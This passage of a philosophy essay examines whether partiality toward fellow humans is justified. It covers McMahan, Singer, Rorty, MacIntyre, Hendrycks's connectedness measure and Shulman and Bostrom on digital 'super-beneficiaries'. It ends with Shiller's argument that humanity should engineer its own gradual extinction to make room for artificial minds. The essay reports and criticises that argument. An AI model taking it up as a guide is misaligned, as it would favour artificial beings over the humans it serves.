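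McMahan rejects the idea that our practices create the bond. Not long ago, people hid those with severe cognitive disabilities in grim institutions and forgot about them. If practices determine who our fellows are, he says, the people in those institutions had a weaker claim on us then than they have now, which can't be right. But the comparison with a family helps here too. If a father puts his disabled son in a home and never visits him, the boy is still his son, and that is why the neglect is so bad. A bond that begins at birth can give someone a claim even while everyone ignores it.

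### Persons and those who could have been persons

In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) suspects that most people who seem to favour humans are really modal personists, who give special weight to persons and also to beings that are not persons but could have been. A girl whose brain was starved of oxygen at birth could have been a person if the midwife had noticed sooner, but no mishap at birth stopped a pig from becoming one. The view would also explain the fire brigade's response to the home for people with dementia, since the residents used to be persons.

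Kagan isn't confident that modal personism can be defended, and it is hard to see why how much someone counts now should depend on what she could have been. A woman who could have been a doctor may not write prescriptions. It is also not obvious why someone should count more because she could have been a person if an embryo doesn't count more because it could still become one. And if a girl's disability is genetic, she could have been a person only with different genes. Once we allow changes of that kind, it is less clear that a pig couldn't have been a person too.

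McMahan raises a similar difficulty for a related view, on which every human being has the standing that goes with typical human nature, whatever she is like herself. He imagines that all human beings are born sinful and therefore deserve damnation, except for one woman whom God created without sin. If the nature of her kind settled how God should treat her, God ought to damn her too, but a just God would surely judge the woman by what she herself is like.

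Even if modal personism is true, it does not justify partiality towards humans. It is a view about which beings have greater standing, and Martians would have as much reason to respect that standing as we do. An alien with a mind like ours would be a person too, so it would count as much as a human being. Anyone who thinks we may favour the human over the alien still needs a relationship that justifies doing so.

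### What a shared history would justify

Pugh and his co-authors look for such a relationship. They begin with a case in which a man at the end of a pier can save either one drowning stranger or two. He can't defend saving the one by pointing out that she was of his own race, so belonging to the same group is not enough to justify partiality. The philosopher John Cottingham thinks a form of partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible pictures of a flourishing human life. He rules out racial partiality because the evidence suggests that people flourish better without it. Pugh and his co-authors object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on its actual effects, so Cottingham would have to accept racial favouritism in a society where it did help people flourish.

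They suggest instead that human beings may favour one another because of their shared history. Over a long biological and cultural past, humans developed the capacities that make them persons, and they did so only with one another. Chimpanzees share only an earlier part of that past. On this view, the history justifies the partiality, not species membership as such. If a band of Neanderthals had survived, we would share much of the relevant history with them, and it would seem arbitrary to exclude them because biologists had given them another name.

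A history like this can connect people, though not very closely. Two strangers who learn that their grandfathers worked in the same coal mine may feel some warmth, and one might buy the other a drink, but it would be odd for him to lend the other his savings. The people who first learned to speak or to farm are far more distant than anyone's grandfather, and every stranger on Earth is descended from people who took part in some of that history.

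Pugh and his co-authors agree that the reasons for partiality toward humanity are very weak. They suggest that our duties to persons, human or not, may take absolute priority over these reasons, so that partiality would matter only once we had met those duties. McMahan doubts that there are any such reasons, but says that if there were, they would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans.

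Their chapter examines whether partiality for humanity could justify opposing human enhancement, the use of technology to give people abilities beyond the normal range. Such partiality would give people some reason to keep features that come from their shared history, even if losing them would be an improvement in some ways. But it would rule out few enhancements. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argue that moral enhancement may become necessary because small groups will soon be able to destroy the human race. If so, concern for persons would override a preference for human nature as it is. Partiality for humanity also would not rule out life extension, because old age takes away sight, memory and strength, which people value in being human.

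Pugh and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that even this weak partiality is justified. They note that Cottingham and Scheffler both doubt that it is, and admit that it could be speciesism under another name. Still, a weak reason is enough when no reason opposes it. If a change to human nature would benefit no one, people's shared history may be reason enough not to make it.

### Relationships with beings that are not human

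If relationships justify partiality, they can also justify it towards beings that are not human. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, consider artificial minds that reason, enjoy themselves and suffer much as we do. They claim only that such minds are possible. In their view, only psychological and social facts bear directly on moral standing, and social facts include relationships such as parenthood and citizenship. They reject giving extra weight to the human species as such, but they argue that people who make a mind take on special duties towards it.

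Schwitzgebel and Garza describe someone who builds a robot of this kind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to keep it running. After two years she would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, she replies that it owes her its life and should be grateful for the time it has had. They compare her with a couple who painlessly kill their son on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. He has had eight happy years, and the couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. Nobody would accept this as a defence, and Schwitzgebel and Garza see no reason to accept it from the robot's maker.

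They compare a maker's duties with a parent's. If the maker can also choose how cheerful the mind normally is and control the world it lives in, they think her position is closer to a god's. Either way, she would owe the mind more than people ordinarily owe human strangers. If they are right, she might have to pay the robot's $10 before giving the money to a human charity.

Part of what a maker owes may come from responsibility more than partiality. A driver who knocks down a cyclist owes him help that she doesn't owe other injured cyclists, even if she doesn't feel close to him. The duties Schwitzgebel and Garza describe also fall mainly on those who make, buy or adopt a mind, though a society can share responsibility for how it lets people treat such minds. These duties exist only if there is a mind. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a passenger who rescues ASIMO, an endearing Honda robot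 with no feelings, because it is crying for help, while a human stranger drowns.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a measure of closeness that leaves species out altogether. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, argues that a person's concern for others should depend on how much of her own identity they carry. To evaluate an outcome, she multiplies each being's wellbeing (w) by its connectedness to her (c) and adds up the results:

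S = Σ c × w

Someone who assigns herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0 is an egoist, while someone who assigns every sentient being the same figure is a utilitarian. Hendrycks wants a position between the two.

He treats a person's identity as a collection of pieces of information, such as memories, habits and values. In the simplest version of his measure, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it. If only a woman and her husband know a certain joke, he gets half the credit for the joke. More than a billion people speak English, so each of them gets less than a billionth of the credit for her English. Connectedness is the sum of someone's shares, divided by the size of the whole collection. These are some of Hendrycks's estimates for a typical person:

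| Being | Connectedness |
|---|---|
| The person herself | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 |
| Best friend | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 |
| Stranger from the same culture | 7.5 trillionths |
| Foreign stranger | 0.63 trillionths |
| Non-human primate | 0.061 trillionths |

Hendrycks warns that the estimates rest on guesses and that there may be better measures. On these estimates, an AI companion with which someone had shared years of private conversation would count for more than three times as much as her best friend. A foreign stranger would count about ten times as much as a monkey, but a stranger from her own culture would count about twelve times as much as the foreigner. Hendrycks says that his view is not classic tribalism, because race gives negligible reasons for concern. Yet on his figures, sharing a culture makes at least as much difference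 as sharing humanity.

The estimates also give strangers far too little weight. Hendrycks gives 300 million strangers from the same culture a combined connectedness of about 0.0022, roughly a ninth of a best friend's. If the friend and all the strangers would die without help, the formula would favor saving the friend over all of them. Hendrycks rightly points out that strangers together still count for enough to justify policies that help millions of people at a small sacrifice to oneself, but that doesn't make it any easier to accept letting 300 million people die to save one friend.

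Hendrycks adds a way to compare relationships by degree, whatever the two beings are made of. But under his way of dividing the credit, whatever all human beings have in common counts for almost nothing, because eight billion of them have it. People who feel a bond with the rest of humanity usually think it matters that everyone shares what they have in common. His view also explains friendship in a strange way, since it counts the wellbeing of the patient with the broken hip only in proportion to how much of her visitor she carries.

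### One human against many aliens

So far, partiality for humanity could be anything from a slight preference to an overriding one. Suppose that a ship is sinking with one human stranger at the bow and a group of aliens at the stern. The aliens have all the capacities of persons, and each of them has as much to lose as the human. A human rescuer who knows none of them has time to reach only one end. Whom she should save depends on how much it counts that the stranger is human:

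| Weight given to being human | Against 1 alien | Against 10 aliens | Against 1,000 aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker only | Human | Aliens | Aliens |
| One human counts as 20 aliens | Human | Human | Aliens |
| Absolute priority | Human | Human | Human |

With one alien on board, all three views favour the human. Pugh and his co-authors use a similar case, with a burning building instead of a ship, and find it at least plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. That judgement is consistent with a tie-breaker, a weighting or an absolute priority, but their suggestion that duties to persons come first makes it a tie-breaker. Even a tie-breaker disadvantages the alien, since the rescuer could have tossed a coin and given it an even chance.

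McMahan's "marginally more" would be a weighting only slightly above one. In this table it would give the same results as a tie-breaker, but a weighting and a tie-breaker can differ when less than a life is at stake. Suppose the human is about to lose a leg, and the alien a leg and a finger. A tie-breaker favours the alien, who has slightly more to lose, but someone who gives human interests one and a half times the weight would help the human.

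Absolute priority is very hard to believe, because it would have the rescuer leave a thousand people to drown to save the man at the bow. Many would forgive a mother who did that for her child, but the rescuer has never met this man. Even a weighting of twenty looks high compared with how people think about nationality, since a lifeguard who swam past ten drowning foreigners to reach one compatriot would probably lose her job.

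*Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* accepts that favouring compatriots often seems unjustified when choosing whom to rescue. It argues that national partiality is justified only in some settings, whereas partiality towards friends and family is generally justified everywhere. Partiality for humanity might be limited in the same way. People could have reason to keep human languages alive, or to pay for the care of human orphans, but no reason to prefer the human on the ship. If so, the rescuer should toss the coin when there is one alien on board.

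Now suppose the human is trapped behind a jammed door, and the rescuer can free him only by flooding a cabin where one alien is safe. He is as human as before, but most people would say she may not drown the alien to save him. They would probably say the same if ten humans were behind the door, as they would if the person in the cabin were human. McMahan holds that our basic reasons not to kill someone come from what that individual is like, and the alien is a person whatever its relation to the rescuer. Hendrycks thinks we have much stronger reasons not to harm persons than to help strangers, partly because everyone depends on a society that restrains cruelty.

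Someone might be willing to flood the cabin if an alien were inside, but not if a human were. She would be treating the alien's life as worth less than the human's, and her relationship with the human can't show that it is. This goes further than the partiality people show their friends, since nobody may drown a stranger to save a friend.

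## Loyalty to a tribe, and whether humanity is only a larger one

If the bond between two human strangers is as weak as McMahan thinks, a person might do better to be loyal to people she shares more with. Two Poles who meet abroad share a language, a history and probably some family recipes. Most philosophical defences of narrower loyalty concern the nation, though many of the arguments would apply equally well to a faith or a clan.

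### What people owe to the community that taught them

The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre sets out the case for national loyalty in his lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), without finally endorsing it. For MacIntyre, a patriot may be proud of her country's achievements, but she is loyal to the country itself. In the First World War the sociologist Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of culture, and Émile Durkheim supported France as the champion of civilisation. Neither reason is patriotic in this sense, because a Brazilian who cared about civilisation would have had the same reason to back France.

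On the view of morality that MacIntyre calls liberal, such loyalty looks like a vice. To judge morally is to judge as any rational person would, regardless of birthplace or family, and where people learn right from wrong matters no more than where they learn arithmetic. MacIntyre describes a rival morality in which it matters a great deal. On this view, people only ever learn moral rules in the form their own community gives them. Many societies tell children to honour their parents, but they differ on what counts as honouring them and even on what a father is. The goods that justify the rules are also particular. A woman who keeps faith with her neighbours gains her life among those particular people. And because people are weak, they need others around them who expect things of them and help them not to backslide.

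If all this is true, someone cut off from her community will probably lose her grasp of right and wrong, and it makes little sense for her to weigh loyalty to that community against morality. MacIntyre says the whole argument depends on whether these claims are true.

Much of the argument that people need a community to teach them morality and hold them to it is probably right, but it falls short of justifying loyalty to a nation. A nurse who moves from Manila to Oslo at thirty doesn't usually become a worse person, though she has left the community that taught her. She needs some community, and with luck she finds one. Her family, her colleagues and perhaps her parish keep her honest, while nearly all her fellow citizens, old and new, are strangers who will never know whether she behaves badly. The argument works best for groups whose members know one another.

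MacIntyre has another argument that suits nations better. He argues that people understand their lives as parts of longer stories, and that someone who doesn't see her life as part of her country's history won't understand what she owes for its crimes or its benefits. A German born in 1960 had no part in the Holocaust, but she may well think that Germany's debt for it is partly hers. *How Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (Lu, 2020) develops a related idea from Thomas Aquinas, that people owe patriotism to the "sources of our being". Both ideas could also support loyalty to humanity, since everyone alive has benefited from the invention of farming and writing.

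In MacIntyre's account, a patriot need not support her government. Her unconditional loyalty is to the nation as a project handed down from the past, and she may think that its rulers are wrecking it. Adam von Trott, whom the Nazis executed after the attempt on Hitler's life in 1944, was such a patriot. He wanted to remove Hitler without destroying Germany, so he worked from inside the country, where he had to appear to serve the regime and could not avoid strengthening it. MacIntyre concedes that patriotism can require things that are bad for humankind, and calls it a permanent source of moral danger. He says the same of liberal morality, because it exposes every social tie to criticism that may dissolve it. He also points out that even a liberal state needs soldiers who will die for it without first deciding whether its cause is just.

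### Whether humanity is too large to love

Someone who thinks a nation deserves loyalty may still doubt that anyone can be loyal to eight billion people. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that morality is "thick" from the beginning, meaning full of local detail, and that people reduce it to thin general principles only on special occasions. The American philosopher Richard Rorty takes up this contrast in *Justice as a larger loyalty* (1997). People know less about each larger group they belong to, from family to village to nation to humanity. They can tell a detailed story about themselves as members of a family but only a sketchy one as citizens of the world, and it is hard to love something that one can describe only in outline.

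But nobody personally knows a whole nation either. A Brazilian will never meet more than a few thousand of the roughly two hundred million others, and the Brazil she loves consists of songs, food, landscapes and a football team. Humanity also has songs, food and a history that includes eradicating smallpox, but it has no equivalent of a national team because it has no rivals to compete against.

Loyalty also doesn't have to feel like love. A man may visit a tiresome aunt every Sunday for years without much warmth, and she can rely on him more than on relatives who adore her. If humanity is too abstract to love, people may still be loyal to it in the same way, though this kind of loyalty will often lose out when it conflicts with a closer attachment.

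### Rorty and Singer on how loyalty widens

Rorty says that most people would hide a son from the police, and many would lie to give him an alibi. If an innocent man then goes to prison because of the lie, they feel torn, usually intensely if he is a neighbour and less so if he is a stranger of another class or nation. Rorty suggests that this conflict, which we might naturally describe as one between loyalty and justice, is between two loyalties, one to the family and one to a group large enough to include the prisoner. "Justice" would then be a name for their largest current loyalty.

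Rorty takes from the philosopher Annette Baier the idea that morality starts as trust within a family or clan. It widens when groups that might have fought reach an agreement without force and come to see each other as people like themselves. For Rorty, being rational and acquiring a larger loyalty are the same activity described in two ways. He would therefore give up the idea that people have obligations to one another simply as members of a species, because he thinks humanity becomes a moral community to the extent that people build one.

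Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, also starts with the family and the tribe, but he gives reason a larger role. Someone who has to justify her conduct to a whole community can't just say that it benefits her, so she has to offer reasons that the others can accept from a disinterested standpoint. Once she is used to doing this, she can ask why only her own community should count. In a passage reproduced in *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), he says that stopping at our own species is as arbitrary as stopping at our own race. He thinks the only justifiable place to stop is where the circle includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain.

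Singer needs more than the habit of giving disinterested reasons to reach that conclusion. Members of a fishing cooperative may insist on quotas that are fair to every member, yet feel no pressure to offer quotas to boats from the next port. They would feel that pressure only if they already thought membership made no difference, which a defender of the tribe denies.

The two philosophers also disagree about what could halt the widening. Rorty thinks hard times can halt or even reverse it. In a famine, sharing food with the neighbours may be disloyal to one's own family. If cows turned out to carry a virus that was harmless to them but always fatal to humans, he suspects people who half believe in animal rights would join in the slaughter. He also considers whether democracy depends on a level of wealth that some regions can reach but the whole world can't. If it does, the rich democracies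 would have to choose between keeping their free institutions and dealing justly with poorer countries. Rorty says he has no idea what they should do. He thinks calling one's own choice the rational one is "an empty compliment" to oneself.

Singer thinks fear and hunger can explain why people stop caring about outsiders without showing that outsiders no longer matter. He does recognise a practical limit on whom people can help. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) notes that when Hadrian ruled Rome, the victims of a flood on the other side of the world would have died before anyone in Rome heard of it. A Roman who ignored them did nothing wrong, but that excuse doesn't apply to someone who can now send help by telephone.

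Singer could agree to kill the infected cows if nothing else would save the human race, so they are not a good test of this disagreement. A better test would be a case where the carriers are the people of one remote valley, who feel perfectly well. Rorty could explain why frightened governments might bomb the valley, and as a loyal liberal he could also say that they shouldn't. But he could not say that the people in the valley have a claim on everyone else that holds even if nobody outside feels any loyalty to them.

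Rondel (2015), in *Appraising Justice as Larger Loyalty*, makes a similar objection, though he agrees with Rorty that justice does not come from pure reason. He says people can demand justice, but loyalty is an inclination of the heart, like love, and nobody can compel it. That goes a little too far, since a neglected friend does have a complaint, as Scheffler says. But that complaint depends on the friendship, whereas the people in the valley can have a complaint of injustice against governments that never had any tie with them. It is hard to see how a larger loyalty could explain that.

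### Why it is hard to stop at humanity

If Rorty is right, humanity is a large tribe that people are still putting together. If Singer is right, it is a stage on the way to a wider circle. Someone who wants to give humanity her final loyalty has to answer both of them, and the difficulty can be put as an argument:

1. Loyalty to humanity either needs a justification beyond the fact of being human or it doesn't.
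2. If it doesn't, loyalty to a tribe needs no justification beyond the fact of belonging to it, and the tribe's claim is as good as humanity's.
3. If it does, the justification must give people a reason to care about humans outside their own tribe.
4. The reasons that people usually give are impartial. Foreigners suffer as compatriots do, and nobody chooses where to be born.
5. Pigs suffer too, and nobody chooses a species to be born into, so the same reasons apply beyond humanity.
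6. Either humanity's claim is no better than the tribe's, then, or it is no better than the claim of a wider group that includes other animals.

A strong feeling that we owe special loyalty to a group doesn't settle whether we do. Singer points out in *Outsiders* that thinkers of many times and places found it obvious that people have special obligations to their own race or religion. Few philosophers today accept such obligations merely because they seem obvious, and he infers that they shouldn't accept special obligations to fellow citizens for that reason either. An equally strong feeling about fellow humans would be no better evidence.

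Still, if a man's tribe has as good a claim on him as humanity has on his neighbour, it follows only that she can't tell him his loyalty is a mistake, not that either of them should give theirs up. This matters a great deal if his tribe is about to attack hers, but hardly at all if he is organising a folk festival. Reasons for caring about foreigners can also be partial. The shared history that Pugh and his co-authors describe connects people to foreigners more closely than to pigs. But they think it justifies very little partiality, so it can hardly explain why loyalty to humanity should override other loyalties.

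### Loyalties within loyalties

People usually have more than one loyalty. Ewin, in *Loyalties, and Why Loyalty Should be Ignored*, mentions his loyalties as a Ewin, an Australian and a philosopher, and most people could make a similar list without ever having to rank it. Loyalty to humanity might be one more item on the list, in which case a person could also stay loyal to her tribe, provided that she respected her duties to outsiders.

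MacIntyre reports the complaint that patriotism kept within the limits of impartial morality is "emasculated". Suppose two communities each need the same land to survive. Impartial morality gives equal weight to everyone on both sides, but a patriot has to take her own community's side and may have to fight for it. If she drops her country's cause whenever it conflicts with impartial morality, her patriotism amounts to little more than slogans.

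One possible reply to MacIntyre starts from friendship, which Birondo uses in *Patriotism and Character* as the model for a less extreme patriotism. A man who would lend his friend a month's wages but wouldn't help him rob a shop is still a wholehearted friend. Similarly, the people of an upstream village can bargain hard over the river and go without for one another's sake in a drought, while accepting that they may not leave the village downstream with nothing to drink. If there is only enough water for one village, MacIntyre is right that no compromise will satisfy both loyalties. But most conflicts between peoples are over less than survival, and in those people can do a lot for their own side while respecting such limits.

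So a person doesn't have to choose between her tribe and humanity, but this arrangement doesn't make humanity the widest loyalty. The upstream villagers owe the others water because the others will suffer and die without it, and so will the deer that drink from the river. Perhaps the villagers owe deer much less than they owe people, but anyone who thinks loyalty should stop at humanity still has to explain why.

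### Royce's rule

The American philosopher Josiah Royce thought loyal people already had what they needed to tell good loyalties from bad. Rondel quotes his claim in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908) that in loyalty lies "the fulfillment of the whole moral law". Rorty said he did not disagree with the book but found it neither original nor inspiring.

Royce reasoned that if loyalty is valuable, it is valuable in other people too, including one's enemies. He therefore considered a cause good if it supports loyalty among others, and bad if it destroys their loyalties. He called this being loyal to loyalty.

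A gang that lives by robbing families fails this test, as does an army that breaks up the peoples it conquers. Slave traders failed it every time they sold a husband away from his wife. A tribe that lives quietly beside its neighbours passes. By Royce's rule, then, someone loyal to humanity can tell the man next door that his loyalty is as good as hers as long as his tribe leaves other people's loyalties intact, and worse if it doesn't.

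Some of MacIntyre's examples are harder for Royce. For certain border peoples, such as the Scottish Gaels and the Bedouin, raiding their settled enemies was an essential part of a good life, and the settled peoples thought it their duty to pacify the raiders. Each side, in acting on its loyalty, threatened what the other was loyal to. Royce could reply that the raiders can give up raiding and stay loyal to one another. That seems the right answer, but it is easier to give if one already thinks the raids are wrong.

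His rule also extends beyond humanity. It would protect visitors from space who were devoted to one another as much as it protects any human tribe. It would give caged hens almost no protection, because whatever attachments they form are hardly loyalties to a cause, so their suffering would have to count for some other reason.

### Whether partial people come to respect everyone

In his 1997 lecture *The ethical credentials of partiality*, Cottingham tries to show that partiality can lead to respect for everyone. He begins by denying that impartiality guarantees such respect. He imagines Gerard, a talentless young man whose ambition is to get drunk and kick people's heads in, and asks why a detached observer should think anything of value was lost if a bus ran him over. William Godwin, an early champion of impartiality, held that one should save an archbishop from a fire before his chambermaid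 because the archbishop was worth more.

Cottingham is right that a detached observer might rank people by their gifts, but one who gives equal interests equal weight will not. A beating hurts Gerard as much as it would hurt an archbishop. This observer might still save the archbishop first if many people depended on him, but she would do it for their sake and not because his life was worth more.

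Cottingham also argues that virtue grows from the inside outwards. People learn to care about others in families and friendships, and so acquire settled habits of feeling that they can't confine to a few favourites. He suggests that true generosity can't fully develop in someone who is small-minded and mean towards the people he meets every day. Cottingham doesn't object to favouritism as such. A man may make his nephew a director of the firm he has built up, but a pope may not make his nephew a cardinal, because the office isn't the pope's to give away.

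A concentration camp guard may go home at five o'clock to a family that finds him generous and affectionate. Cottingham argues that such a guard only imitates a virtuous man, since real tenderness would have made him feel for the prisoners. This may be true of some guards. But Cottingham acknowledges that Aristotle thought deeply about virtue and still accepted slavery, and he admits that none of his own arguments is watertight. He also gives the guard an odd reason to change, because even if cruelty at work spoils a man's love for his children, the prisoners have a much stronger complaint than the children do.

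If virtue spreads as Cottingham hopes, it is hard to see why it would stop with human beings. He quotes William Blake asking whether he can see another's woe "and not be in sorrow too". A child who has learned to feel this sorrow will probably be upset by a lame horse. The rule about other people's cream may also apply more widely than Cottingham allows, because it is far from obvious that every forest and river is humanity's to give away.

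### A brotherhood that needs no enemy

Members of a tribe often define themselves by who does not belong, such as neighbouring tribes, but humanity has had no such neighbours. The philosopher Roger Wertheimer argues in *Understanding Speciesism* that human brotherhood is an inclusive ideal. As most people understand it, being human is enough to make someone a moral equal, but it isn't necessary. People have always told stories about elves, imps and gods, and more recently about the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina, and readily accept that such beings could be their equals.

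Wertheimer also gives an account of moral progress that competes with Singer's. He says people came to treat the oppressed as equals because they were constantly reminded that the oppressed were fellow human beings, not because of arguments about their sentience or self-consciousness. The ideal is also not especially selfish, since it requires healthy adults to make large sacrifices for people with severe disabilities, whom a club designed to benefit its members would leave out.

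All this separates humanity from most tribes, but the difference may not last once there are outsiders. The people of a remote island who have never met anyone else might have a word for themselves that just means "people". If they look after everyone they know of, their loyalty is as inclusive as it can be. If a ship then arrives, they will feel the same about one another as before, but they will now be a tribe and will have to decide what they owe the sailors. Humanity may be in the same position as the islanders before the ship arrived.

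Wertheimer says that people can hardly avoid accepting other beings as equals when neither side can overpower the other, both gain from cooperating, and they can reason together about right and wrong. The islanders and the sailors might meet those conditions. But if the sailors are starving and unarmed, or if they have cannon, his description no longer explains why either group would treat the other as equals. In a note, he adds that ordinary moral ideas are generally consistent with shunning harmless persons whose bodies are revolting enough. He also says that his kind of speciesism is compatible with thinking that humans should favour one another over outsiders, much as brothers do. Given these views, Williams's comparison between loyalty to the species and loyalty to an ethnic group seems fair.

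Human brotherhood need not make the islanders hostile. They could feed the sailors because hungry people need food, and then, as Rorty would advise, find out whether the two groups could trust each other enough to become one community. They would not have to love the island any less. But their loyalty to one another could not be their reason for feeding the sailors on the first night.

Animals have always been outsiders, and they can't negotiate their way in. This doesn't trouble Wertheimer, who thinks that human equality implies nothing about animals, and that anyone who wants people to give up their pleasures for the sake of animals must still give a reason. Singer's reason is that a caged hen suffers, and that her suffering doesn't depend on whether she belongs to a tribe.

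## Concern for all conscious beings, and the argument for replacing humanity

Singer holds that the hen's suffering counts as much as equal suffering in anyone else, human or not. The classic defence of this idea is Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian treatise that Singer has called the best book on ethics ever written.

### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick starts with a single life. Someone who puts off the dentist and has a far worse toothache next year has treated next year's pain as less important merely because it comes later. He thinks anyone can see on reflection that this is a mistake, because a person's good is a whole whose parts fall at different times, and no part counts for more just because it is happening now. He then treats the good of the universe as a whole made up of the goods of separate individuals. He says nobody's good matters more than anyone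 else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", although helping one individual may do more good than helping another. He also finds it evident that a rational being should aim at good generally and not just at a part of it. From these claims he derives a maxim of benevolence, that each of us should care about anyone else's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less sure what it is or how to bring it about.

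The comparison between moments and individuals is weaker than it looks. The woman who goes to the dentist today is the same woman who eats comfortably next year, so she gets something for her pain. When one person suffers so that another can gain more, nobody is in her position. Sidgwick can do without the comparison, because he thinks his claims are self-evident anyway. But a critic can accept that everyone's good is equally important and still deny that each of us has to aim at all of it. A father may agree that his daughter matters no more to the universe than any other child, and add that he is her father and not the universe. (Whether the universe can have a point of view at all is a separate problem. The phrase need only mean counting everyone's good equally when deciding what to promote.)

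Anyone who aims at the general good will find it hard to count only human beings. Utilitarians, who want to produce as much happiness as possible, have mostly counted every being capable of pleasure and pain, and Sidgwick thought it would be arbitrary to leave any of them out. He also thought it contrary to common sense to hold, as some respected moralists of his time did, that cruelty to animals was wrong only because it made people crueller to one another.

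### Care for those nearby as a means

Most people think they owe more to some people than to others. Sidgwick lists duties to parents, spouses and children, then to friends and neighbours, and then to fellow countrymen and, "perhaps", people of one's own race. Few readers today would accept the last of these, so the fact that the other duties are familiar is not enough to justify them.

Sidgwick supports narrower loyalties as a means to the universal good. Even someone who cares only about that good, he says, should mostly look after a small number of people, and should do more for them the closer they are to her. A mother, for example, knows that her son's stomach aches come on before maths lessons, and she is in the house at three in the morning, so she looks after him better than a stranger would, even one who loved him just as much.

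This support holds only while the facts behind it remain true. If the money for the boy's piano lessons would do more good at a malaria clinic, his mother needs some other reason to spend it on the lessons. She may have one, since a parent who made such comparisons every week would probably be a worse parent. But then she has to believe that her love for her son is justified only as a means, without treating it as one. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objects to this separation between a person's theory and the dispositions that make her who she is.

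An impartial person can favour the whole human species on similar grounds. The philosopher Jeff Sebo does so in *The Moral Circle*, one of three books reviewed in Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025). Sebo says that humanity is still early in its education, and has a right and a duty to look after itself so that it can look after others. But he thinks that if humans ever become able to sustainably devote most of their resources to other beings, they may have a duty to do so.

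### The utility monster and the digital mind

Counting everyone equally normally leads to sharing. A man with two blankets should give one to a neighbour who has none, because the neighbour will benefit more from it. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an exception, a "utility monster" that gains far more from whatever other people give up than they lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick thought unacceptable. The British philosopher Derek Parfit found it difficult to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population would have the same effect and is easy to imagine.

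Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that people may one day build such creatures, which they call "super-beneficiaries": beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might need far less energy than a human body. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Because computers switch much faster than neurons fire, a digital mind might also live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Its pleasures might be more intense than ours, too. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few seconds, but no meal can improve those chances nearly as much in the same time. There was therefore more selection pressure for agonising pain than for equally intense pleasure.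 Engineers could give digital minds pleasures as intense as those pains.

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to superhuman efficiency, and only one has to work, so their argument doesn't depend on every example being persuasive. Some aren't. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, for instance, engineers could build a mind whose only wish is that the universe contain at least fourteen stars. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with that account of well-being, not that the mind is doing very well.

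A commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that the original paper fails to distinguish between one being that benefits enormously and a great many beings that each benefit a little. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks claims should be compared individually, not added together. She may accept that a digital mind with a thousand years to lose has a stronger claim than she has, and still deny that a billion small pleasures add up to a reason to let her die.

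Non-utilitarians have to worry too. If machines take most of the jobs, a government might pay every citizen a basic income. But if digital minds count as citizens, they can copy themselves in moments, and the budget will soon be split among so many of them that an equal payment no longer keeps a human alive. If the government pays according to benefit instead, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind before it funds a day for a human. Equal votes would let the copies win every election. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states could limit copying, as they would probably limit reproduction if people could make babies out of garden waste every few minutes.

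People could also decide not to create such minds. On the view that morality is about making people happy rather than creating more happy people, nobody wrongs a digital mind by never building it. But this view doesn't help once the minds exist, because their happiness then counts too.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by it. Humans might think it more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger than today's. The bargain is attractive, but a utilitarian who was sure of her theory and had nothing to fear from humans would have reason to break it, since the last 0.01% would do more good in the hands of digital minds.

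### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives an argument on which humans should not hold on to their share. It has roughly these steps:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to fall in love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
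3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if different individuals will then exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings and not to humans.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to living people would be low.
6. Once artificial lives can be significantly better than human ones, and make more efficient use of resources, we should therefore engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

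Shiller's proposal would let people go on having children if they wished, and it does not involve force or suicide. Each generation might be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller calls this "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't say that we would be obliged to do it.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Shiller defends it from a more easily accepted principle, that we should not benefit ourselves in ways that harm future generations far more. Heating the planet for profit violates this principle. But a different climate policy would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most of the people who suffer in a hotter world would not exist in a cooler one. Heating the planet must therefore be wrong because it means choosing a future with worse lives over one with better lives, not because it makes those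 particular people worse off. We would be making the same choice if we could bring about a much better future with little sacrifice and didn't. Shiller adds that nearly every large policy does some good and some harm in the distant future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

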